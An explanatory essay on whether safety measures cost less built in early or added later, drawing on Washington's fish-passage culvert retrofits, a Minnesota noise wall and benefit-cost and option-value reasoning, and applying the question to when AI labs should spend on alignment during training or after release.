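# Is safety cheaper to build in early or to add later? The evidence from highways and other infrastructure, and what it implies for AI labs

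## The question and the terms it needs

Engineers and planners often say that safety costs less to build in from the start than to add later. This belief affects spending on roads, buildings and power plants, and it now comes up in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies must decide when to pay for safety. Two recent American highway projects show why the claim is hard to accept or reject as a whole.

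In June 2026 the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT) dug out a stretch of State Route 3, across Puget Sound from Seattle, to replace a culvert, a pipe that carries a stream under a road, that fish could not get through. *Detours ahead* (Cochran and Krulish, 2026) lists chum and coho salmon among the species the creek may support. A culvert can block fish if its water runs too fast or too shallow, or if it ends in a small waterfall. According to WSDOT's *Improving fish passage*, most of the state's culverts were built decades before engineers fully understood what fish need, and they met the standards of their time. Crews replaced the old pipe with a box culvert 150 feet long, according to WSDOT's *SR 3, SR 16 and SR 166, Gorst Vicinity*. The schedule in WSDOT's *Temporary roadway removal* allowed 16 days of complete closure, with double shifts, in the season when the water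 is low and fewer fish are in the stream. The local station KIRO 7 reported detours of seven miles for cars and 28 miles for trucks.

The Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) had an easier time in New Hope, a suburb of Minneapolis, where it added a noise wall beside Highway 169, a road already in use, without having to take the highway apart. The wall, built between June 2023 and spring 2024, is about 2,800 feet long and 20 feet tall. It blocks the direct path of sound from the traffic to the houses, which is the purpose of such walls according to MnDOT's *Noise walls*. Crews also cleared trees, installed guard rail and did some utility work, according to MnDOT's *Standalone Noise Barrier*. Drivers lost the use of a ramp for some months, as the City of New Hope's *Highway 169 noise barrier construction* had warned.

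The culvert seems to support spending early, but the wall does not, or at least not obviously. There are sensible reasons to expect the claim to hold in general. A designer starting from scratch can move the road, which a maintenance engineer cannot do. *Ameliorating the Effects of Roads*, a National Academies report, observes that most transportation projects improve existing systems, and that planners have fewer ways to limit the damage in those projects. It also says that leaving a place undisturbed usually works out better than repairing the damage later, though this is a principle about ecological results and could be true even where the repair is cheap. But the report also observes that new and unforeseen effects often appear as people build and use roads, and a designer cannot include protection against a harm that nobody has noticed yet.

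An AI lab, meaning a company or institute that trains large AI models, has the same problem. If early safety measures are much cheaper than late ones, the lab should spend heavily before training, while it still knows little about how the finished model will behave. If late measures cost about the same, it can wait and spend on the problems that appear. A lab that wrongly spends early pays for precautions against problems that never occur, while one that wrongly waits may have to repeat the most expensive part of its work or release a model that it cannot properly fix.

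### Four choices open to a builder

Mitigation here means a feature or action that reduces the harm a road, building, plant or model would otherwise cause. Road ecologists use the word a little more widely. The National Academies committee puts avoiding harm first, then minimizing it, then compensating for it, for instance by paying into a scheme that restores wetland elsewhere. Off-site compensation doesn't change the road, so whether to act early or late matters mostly for avoiding and minimizing harm.

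The incremental cost of a measure is how much more a project costs with the measure than without it. MnDOT puts the New Hope job at $2.6 million, including the work on trees, guard rail and utilities. The whole sum counts as the incremental cost of the wall, because without the wall there would have been no job. Suppose MnDOT had built the same wall while rebuilding the highway. Crews might have cleared those trees and moved those utilities anyway, in which case that work would not count toward the wall's incremental cost. Comparing the full price of a late project with the incremental cost of an early one is therefore valid only if the late project had no other purpose.

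A builder who suspects that a project may cause harm can respond in one of four ways. The most direct is to build in a protective measure now, which means including it in the original design and paying for it when the project is first built. For example, a culvert wide enough for fish is a built-in measure if it is included when the road above it is first built.

The builder can instead make provision, which means accepting a small early expense to make a later addition cheap. The standard example is empty conduit, a tube that an electrician lays inside a wall so that someone can pull wires through it years later without opening the wall. Provision protects nobody until someone makes the addition, and it makes that work cheaper only if the builder guessed roughly what would be needed, since a conduit in the wrong wall is no use.

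A retrofit is mitigation that an owner adds to something already built and in use. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) puts noise work on an existing highway in a separate class, "usually called a retrofit project". One advantage of a retrofit is that the owner can measure the harm before spending anything, while a designer has to rely on forecasts. MnDOT, for example, ranks possible sites for new walls by the noise that residents already live with, the number of homes beside the highway and the cost-effectiveness of a wall.

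Owners can also combine a retrofit with other work. At one intersection in Gorst, near the State Route 3 site, WSDOT plans to replace a culvert and build a roundabout in the same project. WSDOT also corrects fish barriers within the boundaries of its larger highway projects, according to its *Federal court injunction for fish passage*, which concerns a 2013 court order to fix the state's culverts. Sharing one excavation and one set of detours ought to lower the incremental cost of each job.

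The remaining choice is to wait for renewal, the replacement of the whole asset at the end of its life, when a builder can put the measure into the successor. Waiting can be an excuse for doing nothing. It can also be a reasonable plan if the replacement is due soon, because a retrofit that lasts three years before a demolition crew removes it is poor value. The rules of MnDOT's *Standalone Noise Barrier* program reflect this reasoning. The program pays for walls only along highways that have no noise protection and no major construction on the schedule. Where the department is going to add lanes or realign the road, it considers walls as part of that project. (A major reconstruction may keep much of the old road, so it is not always a renewal in the full sense, but for a wall the effect is similar.)

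A feature can be integral or an add-on. An integral feature is part of the structure that carries the load. The old Gorst culvert held up the ground and the pavement above it, so crews could not enlarge it without removing the road. A builder can attach an add-on without rebuilding that structure. The New Hope wall, for example, stands on its own posts next to the pavement.

Measures against the same harm can fall into different categories. A wall can reduce traffic noise, and so can running the road below the surrounding land, but an existing road cannot be lowered without rebuilding it. Replacing an integral feature does not always require digging it out. At Chico Creek, also on State Route 3, WSDOT left in place two culverts it had installed more than 50 years earlier, built a bridge elsewhere and moved the creek under it, according to AASHTO Journal's *WSDOT Project Keeps Traffic, Fish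 Moving During Construction*.

### How a lab makes a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It consists mainly of a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To train it, a lab runs it on real text, compares its predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The lab repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, in stages that use different text for different purposes.

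*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete recipe for a small research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the recipe is a good illustration.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text. In this recipe, it used 500 billion tokens from the web. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has no settled role. Given a question, the model may answer it or add four more questions, as in an exam paper.

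Midtraining is a training stage that is shorter than pretraining and uses selected documents. Tice and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for it. Half came from long web documents, nearly all the rest from higher-quality text, and a small part from multiple-choice questions. They also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Researchers disagree about whether midtraining is a separate stage or just the end of pretraining.

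Post-training teaches the model to act as an assistant. The lab first fine-tunes the model on example conversations. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million, including about 150,000 on safety. The lab then does preference training, adjusting the model to favor the better of two answers in each example. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 of these pairs, including 26,000 on safety. They point out that research on making models behave well has concentrated on post-training.

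A deployment safeguard is a filter, instruction or monitor that a lab adds to a finished model without retraining it. For example, a filter might reject requests for help with a weapon before they reach the model, and a monitor might scan conversations and alert staff.

These stages differ enormously in size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so that

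C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With 6.9 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, pretraining comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. Since N stays the same from stage to stage, the division of computing roughly follows the division of tokens.

| Stage | Material in Tice and colleagues' recipe | Approximate share of training tokens |
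|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion tokens of general web text | 90% |
| Midtraining | 50 billion tokens of selected documents | 9% |
| Post-training | 4 billion tokens of conversations, then 270,000 pairs of answers | 1% |
| Deployment safeguard | None, since training is over | 0% |

The shares are also approximate because longer passages take somewhat more computing per token, which raises the true figure for midtraining. Commercial labs may divide their computing quite differently. Many now give post-training a larger share, because they have models practice on long problems and reward the solutions that work, but they seldom publish the split. Tice and colleagues still say pretraining typically uses the most computing. Even their own small base models each took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialized Nvidia chip. A lab that decides after pretraining that it wants different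 data has to repeat most of that computing, unless work at a later stage can achieve the same result.

Deployment safeguards need no training of the main model, but a filter that checks every request adds some computing cost to each one for as long as the model is in service.

### What alignment costs

Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. A model that deceives its users, or helps with a crime its developers told it to refuse, is misaligned to that extent, however capable it is.

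Alignment cost is the money, computing, time or lost capability that a lab accepts so that a model behaves as intended. Labs spend money on people who write and grade example answers, computing on extra training runs, and time on safety tests before a release. Lost capability is harder to see on a balance sheet. For example, a model that has learned to be cautious about chemistry may become worse at helping chemists. Alignment cost is also called the alignment tax or the safety tax, but Tice and colleagues use "safety tax" only for lost capability, which they measure as a drop in average scores on tests of general ability. Two researchers who both report a low tax may therefore have measured different things.

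Alignment cost is a kind of incremental cost, so the right comparison is with the same model trained without the safety measure. It is not always clear what counts as a safety measure. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some respects, but it is also most of what customers pay for.

An AI lab has rough equivalents of the builder's four choices. It can build a safety measure in by choosing what goes into pretraining. It can make provision for one, for example by saving copies of the model at intermediate points so that later retraining does not have to start from scratch. It can retrofit a model already in use with more training or a deployment safeguard. Or it can wait for renewal, leaving the problem for the next model.

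For a model, however, "early" and "late" can refer to the stages of training or to the date of release. Post-training comes late in the making of a model but before the public uses it. A safety measure added then may cost the lab more or less than it would have in pretraining, but users never encounter the model without it. A measure added six months after release is late in both senses. Fixing an old culvert so that fish can pass is like adding a measure after release, because the culvert has blocked the stream the whole time the road has been open.

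### What the evidence can settle

The infrastructure record consists of bills, estimates and studies for things that people have built. It covers highway features added long after the roads opened, the cost of requiring mitigation before construction, and measures in buildings, stations and power plants. Its strength is that it reflects real spending on full-size structures. But hardly anyone builds the same road both with and without the measure, so an analyst usually has to estimate one side of the comparison.

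Research on AI models has nearly the opposite strengths. Researchers can train the same model several times and change only the stage at which the safety work happens, which no highway department could afford to do with a road. But the models in these experiments are often far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers usually measure behavior on a test instead of harm in the world. Tice and colleagues, for instance, give the model a description of a situation and ask it to choose between two actions.

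A lab can learn from highways which conditions make delay expensive and which costs people leave out when they compare early with late, but not whether its own models meet those conditions. Unlike the culvert, a model has no embankment resting on it, a lab can copy it at almost no cost, and its successor may arrive within months. Some of those differences should make late changes easier. But an engineer can identify the part of a structure that carries the load from a drawing, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a neural network. Experiments on models are needed to determine whether a safety measure in a model behaves more like the culvert or more like the wall.

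## How to compare an early cost with a late one

A large retrofit bill does not by itself prove that the owner should have acted earlier. An owner who waits keeps the money in the meantime and sometimes finds that the measure was never necessary, but the harm continues until the work is done. A fair comparison has to add up all of these effects.

### The steps in order

The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) has grant applicants start with the baseline, meaning conditions without the project, then estimate costs and effects, put money values on the effects and convert everything to present values. To compare an early safety measure with a late one, the analyst also has to hold the safety outcome the same for both. If a culvert lets every fish through and a later patch lets only half of them through, the patch may look cheaper only because it does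 less. If the late measure can't match the early one, the analyst should count the remaining harm as a cost of the late option.

C is the incremental cost of building the measure in, and R is the incremental cost of retrofitting it. R includes whatever the owner spends because the work comes late, such as traffic control around the site. It arguably also includes the time drivers lose on detours like those at Gorst, although a highway department does not pay for that time.

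The analyst then discounts the later cost by converting it into the sum an owner would have to set aside today to pay it when it falls due. If the retrofit costs R after T years and the money earns a yearly rate r, that sum is R/(1 + r)ᵀ. If r excludes inflation, R has to be in today's prices.

The analyst then adds H, the interim harm, to this, also in money and discounted. H is often the hardest number to find, because losses such as salmon that never hatched have no obvious price. USDOT's last step is for applicants to consider benefits they cannot quantify. An analyst who can't estimate H can still work out how large it would have to be to change the decision, and then judge whether a harm of that size is plausible.

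Finally, the analyst weights the late costs by p, the chance that the owner will turn out to need the measure. This gives

average cost of building in = C

average cost of retrofitting = p × [R/(1 + r)ᵀ + H].

There is no p in the upper line because the builder pays C whether or not the need ever arises. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / [R/(1 + r)ᵀ + H].

If the chance of need is above p*, building in is cheaper on average. If it is below p*, waiting is cheaper.

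### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs $1 million to build in now or $5 million to retrofit in 20 years, and the discount rate is 5%. Over 20 years at 5%, a sum grows by a factor of 2.65, so the retrofit has a present value of $5 million/2.65, or $1.88 million. If going without the measure does no harm in the meantime, the break-even probability of needing the retrofit is 1/1.88, or about 53%. Below that probability, waiting has the lower expected cost, even though the retrofit costs five times as much.

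A retrofit that cost less than 2.65 would have a present value below 1. The break-even probability would then be above 100%, so waiting would be cheaper even if the retrofit were certain to be needed, as long as nobody suffered in the meantime.

With interim harm of H = 2, the late option costs 3.88 whenever the need arises, and the break-even probability falls from 53% to about 26%. The owner pays for the retrofit, but the interim harm usually falls on other people. If the probability is between 26% and 53%, an owner will wait if it counts only its own spending, but will build the measure in if it counts everybody's losses.

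A steady harm of about 0.16 a year for 20 years gives an H of 2. If that harm went on forever, its present value would be 3.2, so an owner who was free to choose would not pay 5 to end it, even though 1 would have been worth spending at the outset if the need was clear. Some harms presumably persist for this reason, and no list of retrofits will include them. The formula assumes that the owner will retrofit if the need arises, perhaps because a court orders it, as with Washington's culverts, or because the harm is growing.

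H is also an average, so it can hide rare but severe harm. An H of 2 could mean a harm of 2 every time, or a harm of 20 in one case out of ten and none in the others. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) points out that environmental damage may be barely noticeable at low levels of pollution and then become severe beyond a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. An analyst who works out the harm in a typical case will miss this.

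### The discount rate

The rate r is one of the most important numbers in the formula, and economists disagree about its value. Pindyck, an economist at MIT, gives the example of a $100 benefit 50 years away, which is worth about $37 today at a rate of 2% but only $14 at 4%. A high rate favors the late option more as the delay grows.

US guidance on discount rates changed in 2023 and has since been reversed. EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data, reports in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% rates in the government's guidance on regulation with a single rate of 2% in 2023. The Trump administration brought back the older guidance. In April 2025 the White House budget director made a similar change for federal programs, revoking a 2023 circular and restoring the one from 1992 (Vought 2025,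 *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). A year later the consultancy Michael Baker (2026) told applicants for federal disaster grants that the rate was back at 7% and that their projects would have to show "stronger, more immediate benefits".

In the example above, with no interim harm, the break-even probability is 30% at a discount rate of 2% and 77% at a rate of 7%. An agency that thought it had a 50% chance of needing the measure would therefore build it in at 2% and wait at 7%.

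The White House budget office (OMB) publishes a separate set of discount rates for cost-effectiveness analysis, and *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) says that they do not apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. Finding the cheaper of two routes to the same outcome looks like a cost-effectiveness question, but it starts to look like a benefit-cost question once the analyst puts a money value on interim harm. Federal analysts may therefore have reason to show the result at more than one rate.

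An analyst who is unsure of the rate should average the present values, not the rates. If 3% and 7% seem equally likely, the retrofit has a present value of either 2.77 or 1.29, and the average is 2.03. A flat 5% gives only 1.88, so averaging the present values lowers the break-even probability from 53% to 49%. Pindyck shows that, in general, uncertainty about future rates lowers the rate an analyst should use, and that the effect grows with the delay.

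### What provision adds

Suppose now that the builder can spend 0.2 on provision, and that this cuts the cost of the later addition from 5 to 1.5. The average cost is 0.2 + p × [1.5/(1 + r)ᵀ + H]. With a 30% chance of need, and everything else as before, the three options compare like this:

| Option | Average cost with no interim harm | Average cost with H = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Build in now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
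| Retrofit if the need arises | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| Provision now, addition if the need arises | 0.37 | 0.97 |

With no interim harm, provision is clearly the cheapest option. It would cost less than building in even if the need were certain, since 0.2 plus the discounted 1.5 is only 0.77. With an interim harm of H = 2, provision and building in cost nearly the same, because provision does not prevent that harm. If the chance of need then rises above about 31%, building in becomes the cheapest option.

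Provision and a plain retrofit leave the same interim harm if the work happens on the same date, so H doesn't affect the choice between them. In this example, provision is better once the chance of need passes about 15%. But at a 30% chance of need, a builder who provides for the right thing only half the time does no better than one who waits.

### Option value

Retrofitting costs only 0.57 on average in this example because the owner can wait 20 years to see whether the need appears and pay only if it does. Option value is the value of waiting to learn more before making a choice that is hard to undo. The idea came from economists concerned with nature who worried that people would act too soon.

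Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the value of waiting before an irreversible decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their model, as Fisher restated it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), a planner can develop a piece of land in either of two periods. Development is permanent, and by the second period the planner will know how much the land was worth in its natural state. Planners usually replaced that unknown value with its average and decided at once. This method leaves out the gain from deciding after the value is known, so it makes early development look better than it is. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion using the example of a proposed ring highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who work with averages will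 choose the irreversible project too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that could become farmland. Keeping the forest for both periods yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary. Keeping it at first and clearing it in the second period yields 140 either way. Somebody who waits to see which it is therefore gets 320 or 140, while somebody who commits now to keeping the forest forever gets 320 or 60. Somebody who clears it now can never get the 320.

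Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory usually can't get its money back if the market worsens, so investing now means giving up the chance to wait and learn more. The company should count that lost chance as part of the factory's cost.

Irreversible harm is a reason to adopt a safety measure early, because an owner who waits may lose something that no later spending can restore. But when the money spent on the measure can't be recovered, there is also a reason to wait, because the harm may never come. Pindyck stresses that these considerations matter only under uncertainty, because a planner who knew the future could compare the present values and would never regret the choice.

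In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a government that can spend $2 billion to end emissions of a pollutant that lingers for decades. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the annual damage per ton from then on will be $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Ending emissions now brings $2.5 billion in benefits, so it is worthwhile under a conventional analysis. But waiting ten years, and then acting only if the figure is $30, is worth $87 million more.

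The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the original case, 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, so that the damage is harder to reverse, acting now is better by $162 million. Pindyck then goes back to 2% and widens the uncertainty, so that the damage per ton will be either nothing or $40. The average is still $20, but waiting is better by $506 million, even though the bad outcome is worse. This is because the government will act in the bad outcome even if it waits. Acting now has become a bigger mistake in the good outcome, where the government would have spent $2 billion to stop something harmless. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor argument for acting early. The argument needs harm that lasts, or a late remedy that costs more or works less well.

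Pindyck's government pays the same $2 billion whether it acts now or in ten years, which is not how retrofits usually work. With the other numbers unchanged, a late price about 13% higher would be enough to make acting now the better choice. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, make the general point for a company that can add capacity over time. The option to wait comes from being able to add later, and it loses value as later additions become more expensive. They also describe an option on the other side. An owner who can sell or remove what it has installed risks less by acting early, since it can recover part of the cost if the need never comes. (By this reasoning, provision is a way to keep the option to wait from becoming too expensive to use.)

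In the worked example, the owner pays 0.57 on average by waiting and 1.00 by building in, so the option to wait is worth 0.43. The formula already includes that value, through p, and an analyst should not add it again. This result depends on the owner learning by year 20 whether it needs the measure. If it still can't tell, and going without is too dangerous, it has to retrofit regardless and pays the full 1.88. Learning is therefore worth 1.32 to an owner who has already decided to wait, which is different from the 0.43 that the option to wait is worth. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the environmental and business versions of option value along roughly these lines, although Fisher had argued that they were formally equivalent.

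How much option value matters in real decisions is less clear. The economist Charles Sims writes that in environmental policy the effect of irreversible spending is often larger than the effect of irreversible damage, which would favor waiting. Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche, in *Gains d'information du décideur public et valeur d'option des grands projets d'infrastructure*, compared a French motorway with a rival project that would let planners delay the decision to build it, and the choice between them changed once they counted the value of waiting. But in research on Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, described in the OECD chapter, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. For most roads and buildings, an analyst's time is probably better spent getting R, H and p right. Waiting can also change the options themselves if other things come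 to depend on the original design, and a fixed R does not capture that.

### Errors that spoil the comparison

Published figures on early and late costs often come from people who were answering a different question. With the formula, readers can see whether a mistake raises or lowers the result.

Retrofit prices come from the places where somebody did a retrofit, and those places may not be typical. Suppose a retrofit would cost 3 at half of all sites and 7 at the other half. The average is 5, and the break-even probability is 53%, as before. An analyst who sees only the difficult sites, where a retrofit costs 7, will put the break-even probability at 38% and recommend building in too often. The bias can also run the other way. MnDOT counts cost-effectiveness when it ranks places for noise walls, so its completed walls are probably at some of the easier sites. A source that gives prices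 for finished projects without explaining how the owner chose them may have either bias.

Another mistake is to use the total cost of a project instead of the incremental cost. If the retrofit bill of 5 includes 2 for repaving that was due anyway, the true R is 3 and the break-even probability is 88%, not 53%. The same mistake can make building in look too expensive, for example if the cost of a wildlife crossing includes a bridge that the road needed anyway. Possible signs of this mistake are a single price for a project with several purposes and an estimate that lists work unrelated to the measure.

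Analysts also leave out the early measures that nobody ever used. Suppose each of 100 roads has a 30% chance of needing a measure. Building it into all of them costs 100, while waiting leads to about 30 retrofits, which cost 57 in present value. An analyst who counts only the 30 roads that needed the measure will compare an early cost of 30 with a late cost of 57 and wrongly conclude that building early was cheaper. This error is behind many claims of the form "it costs five times as much later". Such a claim may be accurate about R and C, but without p it doesn't show what the owner should have done.

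The last error is to read a benefit-cost ratio as a ratio of late cost to early cost. A measure that costs 1 and prevents 6 in damage has a benefit-cost ratio of 6, and the figures people quote for disaster protection are usually benefit-cost ratios. They compare having the measure with never having it, so they don't show what adding it later would cost, which could be 1 or 10. A reader can catch the mistake by checking whether the larger number is damage avoided or money spent on a retrofit. An analyst who wanted to use such ratios to compare dates would need two, one for the measure built in and one for the same measure added later, and both would have to count the harm done in between.

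## Highway features that were expensive to add later: culverts, animal crossings and buried roads

Washington's culverts are close to a worst case for adding a highway feature late. A court has ordered WSDOT to replace hundreds of them, most while traffic runs overhead, and the department says no other agency in the country has taken on anything comparable. The program's records contain unusually full information about what late work costs, but much less about what early work would have cost.

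### Why old pipes block fish

Highway engineers traditionally chose the smallest culvert that would carry a flood of a given size. A culvert narrower than the stream speeds up the water (O'Shaughnessy, Landi and colleagues, *Conservation Leverage*, 2016), and the fast water can dig out the streambed below the outlet until a small waterfall forms. Young salmon have the most trouble getting through, because they are weaker swimmers than adults and also need to move upstream at times, for instance to escape predators. The federal judge Ricardo Martinez found in *Memorandum and Decision* (2013) that some culverts let fish through when they were new but later became barriers because of erosion or changes in the stream.

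The current remedy is stream simulation, in which engineers measure a natural stretch of the stream and build a channel of similar width, slope and bed material through the crossing. The structure has to be at least as wide as the stream when the stream is full to its banks, so a fish should find the crossing no harder to swim through than the stream on either side.

### What the designers knew

Washington's defense was partly that its engineers had followed the best advice they had. The state's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2018), its appeal to the US Supreme Court, argued that until the mid-1990s the state built nearly all its highway culverts to federal designs. The federal government later sued over those culverts. The state had finished almost all of its 7,000 miles of highway by 1968, before stream simulation was developed in the 1990s.

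Washington State knew early on that culverts could block fish. It had laws against blocking streams as early as 1881. Its fisheries department named culverts as obstructions to spawning salmon in 1949, and a year later its attorney general wrote that the fish-passage law applied to highway culverts. Engineers lacked a good design for a pipe that would let fish through. Gillespie, Unthank and colleagues report in *Flood Effects on Road–Stream Crossing Infrastructure* that designers gave fish little or no thought before the 1970s. In the next two decades they added baffles and small fish ladders, which helped some adult fish but did little for young fish or other species. A bridge across the whole stream would presumably have worked as well in 1960 as it does now, but at a higher price than a pipe.

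The objection is therefore partly right. A slightly better pipe in 1960 might not have solved the problem, and a conscientious engineer might have paid for a fish ladder that a successor had to tear out. A similar problem arose even after the state began correcting its culverts in 1991. By the time of the 2009 trial, WSDOT had completed 143 fish-passage projects as part of other transportation work, and 32 of them already needed more work to meet the current criteria.

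### The court order and the bill

In treaties of 1854 and 1855, tribes in what is now western Washington gave up most of their land and kept the right to fish at their usual places. Twenty-one tribes and the federal government sued the state over its culverts in 2001. Judge Martinez ruled for them in 2007 and issued an injunction in 2013. By then the state transportation department was correcting about eight culverts a year in the area, and he calculated that correcting the worst ones at that rate would take more than a century.

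The injunction gave WSDOT 17 years, until 2030, to fix culverts with at least 200 meters of salmon habitat upstream. WSDOT may put off some of them, as long as they block no more than 10% of the total habitat. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in *United States v. Washington* (2017), and a tied vote in the Supreme Court left it in place.

Public figures for the cost have risen steeply, but they do not all measure the same thing:

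| Year | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nearly $2 billion | Possible cost of the order, as the Associated Press reported it |
| 2019 | $3.8 billion | State estimate of the cost of complying |
| 2022 | $2.4 billion | Money the legislature set aside in one funding package |
| 2023 | $7.3 billion to $7.8 billion | New forecast for the whole program |
| 2024 | $5 billion more | WSDOT's estimate of unmet need, including newly found barriers and failing culverts |

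The first figure is from *Washington loses legal fight* (Le). The next two are from *The cost of removing fish passage barriers could double* (Makings, 2023). The $2.4 billion was never an estimate of the total. The 2023 forecast is from *Huge spike in costs to help salmon could derail WA transportation budget* (Kroman, 2023), and the last figure is from WSDOT's *Fish Passage Program Cost Management Recommendations* (2024).

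Much of this rise has causes other than delay. WSDOT did many of the simpler jobs first. The average project cost $5.3 million in 2018, while those remaining in 2023 averaged $20 million, according to Kroman. Opening the last 10% of habitat that the order requires by 2030 was expected to cost about as much as the first 80%, or roughly eight times as much per unit of habitat. Earlier estimates had also assumed that small creeks would need small, cheap structures, but many of these creeks turned out to run through towns. Construction prices then rose everywhere.

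Delay accounts for some of the cost, because people kept building around the old pipes. Peabody Creek in Port Angeles passes under Highway 101 and then under city streets and buildings, and WSDOT expected to spend $150 million there. Another project in the same city might require the state to buy a hotel.

By June 2025 WSDOT had corrected 176 of the culverts under the injunction and improved access to about 655 miles of stream, around 55% of the habitat that the more important barriers had blocked. Nizam (2025), the head of the department's environmental office, told legislators that existing funds would raise that share to 75% or 80%. State leaders had already told the tribes that the state could not meet the 2030 deadline, and in early 2025 the two sides asked Martinez to send the case to mediation. One tribal chair said in The Daily World's *Costly salmon recovery effort heads toward mediation*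 that the tribes would seek the same amount of habitat but might accept a later schedule.

Culvert work has remained expensive. In June 2026, Seattle DJC's *$140M job to remove culverts* put the cost of removing four barriers on State Route 16 at $120 million to $140 million, or $30 million to $35 million each. Three new crossings under Interstate 5 and a parallel road cost less, at $57.5 million in total, or about $19 million each, according to WSDOT's *I-5/Secret Creek* (2024).

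### Where the money goes

A comparison within Washington shows how much the road on top matters. Around the time of the 2009 trial, the state's forestry agency was spending an average of $54,000, before engineering costs, to replace a barrier with a stream-simulation culvert. WSDOT's average for the same type of culvert was about $659,000, some 12 times as much. All of these were retrofits. Martinez attributed the difference between the agencies to the roads, since forest roads are mostly narrow and unpaved and carry little traffic. (Forest streams may also be smaller on average, which would account for part of the gap.)

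On a busy highway, crews often have to build temporary lanes or a temporary bridge before they can dig, and remove them afterwards. WSDOT found that closing the road completely can be much cheaper. On State Route 96, a crew that kept one lane open in each direction needed two weeks, while a crew on a similar project closed the road, finished in four days and spent a third as much on traffic control. However, full closure moves some of the cost onto drivers.

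Crews are allowed to work in a stream only when they are least likely to harm spawning salmon or their eggs, which can mean a few weeks a year. A job that overruns may have to wait until the next summer, which commits the contractor's people and equipment for longer. Contractors raise their bids to cover this risk. Makers of precast concrete also struggle to keep up with demand because all the crews work in the same weeks.

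Projects cost more when a temporary detour extends beyond the state's property, because WSDOT then has to negotiate with the owners, study the environmental effects on the extra land and sometimes move pipes and cables. The department also competes for contractors and engineers with other large projects around Seattle, including new rail lines. Uneven funding has raised costs further, because stopping a project halfway disrupts crews and can lose a summer of work.

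An early builder would have avoided most of the traffic costs and perhaps some of the land costs, but contractors can be scarce in any year. Washington also paid more because the court's deadline forced it to do work in a few years that it could have spread over decades.

### What a wider crossing costs when one is going in anyway

Gillespie and colleagues cite data from the northwestern United States that suggest making a crossing 50% wider raises the cost of the whole project by 20% to 33%. Much of the work, such as digging the trench and rebuilding the road, is necessary whatever the pipe's size.

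O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found a larger difference. They modeled replacing 461 undersized culverts near Green Bay, in Wisconsin and Michigan, with either pipes as wide as the old culverts or structures 20% wider than the stream. The wide structures cost $40,700 on average, 78% more than the $22,900 for the narrow pipes. The typical old culvert was only about half as wide as its stream, so a wide replacement had to be more than twice the old width. This probably explains much of the gap between this figure and the northwestern one.

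The model also included later costs over 70 years. Wide culverts last longer, clog less and withstand floods better, which saved about $13,300 per culvert and left a net extra cost of roughly $4,500, not counting the benefit to fish. Even without that benefit, the wide culvert was cheaper over its lifetime in 49% of cases. That share fell to 13% under the least favorable assumptions and rose to 76% under the most favorable.

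Limited field evidence supports the flood savings. When Tropical Storm Irene hit Vermont in 2011, two stream-simulation crossings in and around the Green Mountain National Forest survived almost undamaged, while many traditional culverts nearby failed. Two crossings are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result is what we would expect from the design.

These figures and Washington's measure different things, so the ratio of $20 million to $17,800 is meaningless. The Green Bay figures come from a model of mostly small culverts and give the difference in cost between two designs, while Washington's are full costs for difficult sites under major highways. Both sets also describe replacements on existing roads, so neither shows what a wide crossing would have added to the cost of a new highway in 1960.

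The best comparison would be between the costs of WSDOT's standalone projects and those it carried out within larger highway jobs. About two-thirds of its corrections between 1992 and the 2013 decision were part of larger jobs. But the department could not say what those corrections cost, because its records did not separate, for example, the cement in the culvert from the cement in the rest of the project.

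A rough calculation for a single site is still possible. Suppose a narrow crossing costs 1 and a wide one costs 1.20 to 1.33, as in the northwestern data. Building the wide one at first adds 0.20 to 0.33. Replacing a narrow one later costs at least the full 1.20 to 1.33, so the late price is four to six times the early one, before any extra for traffic or land. (The owner also gets a new structure, which should reduce the ratio somewhat if the old one was wearing out.)

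Even at that ratio, whether to build early depends partly on the discount rate. Over 40 years, money grows sevenfold at 5% and 2.2-fold at 2%. By the previous section's break-even formula, an owner who looked only at construction costs would wait at 5% but build the wide crossing early at 2%. Much of the case for building early therefore depends on how the salmon fared in the meantime.

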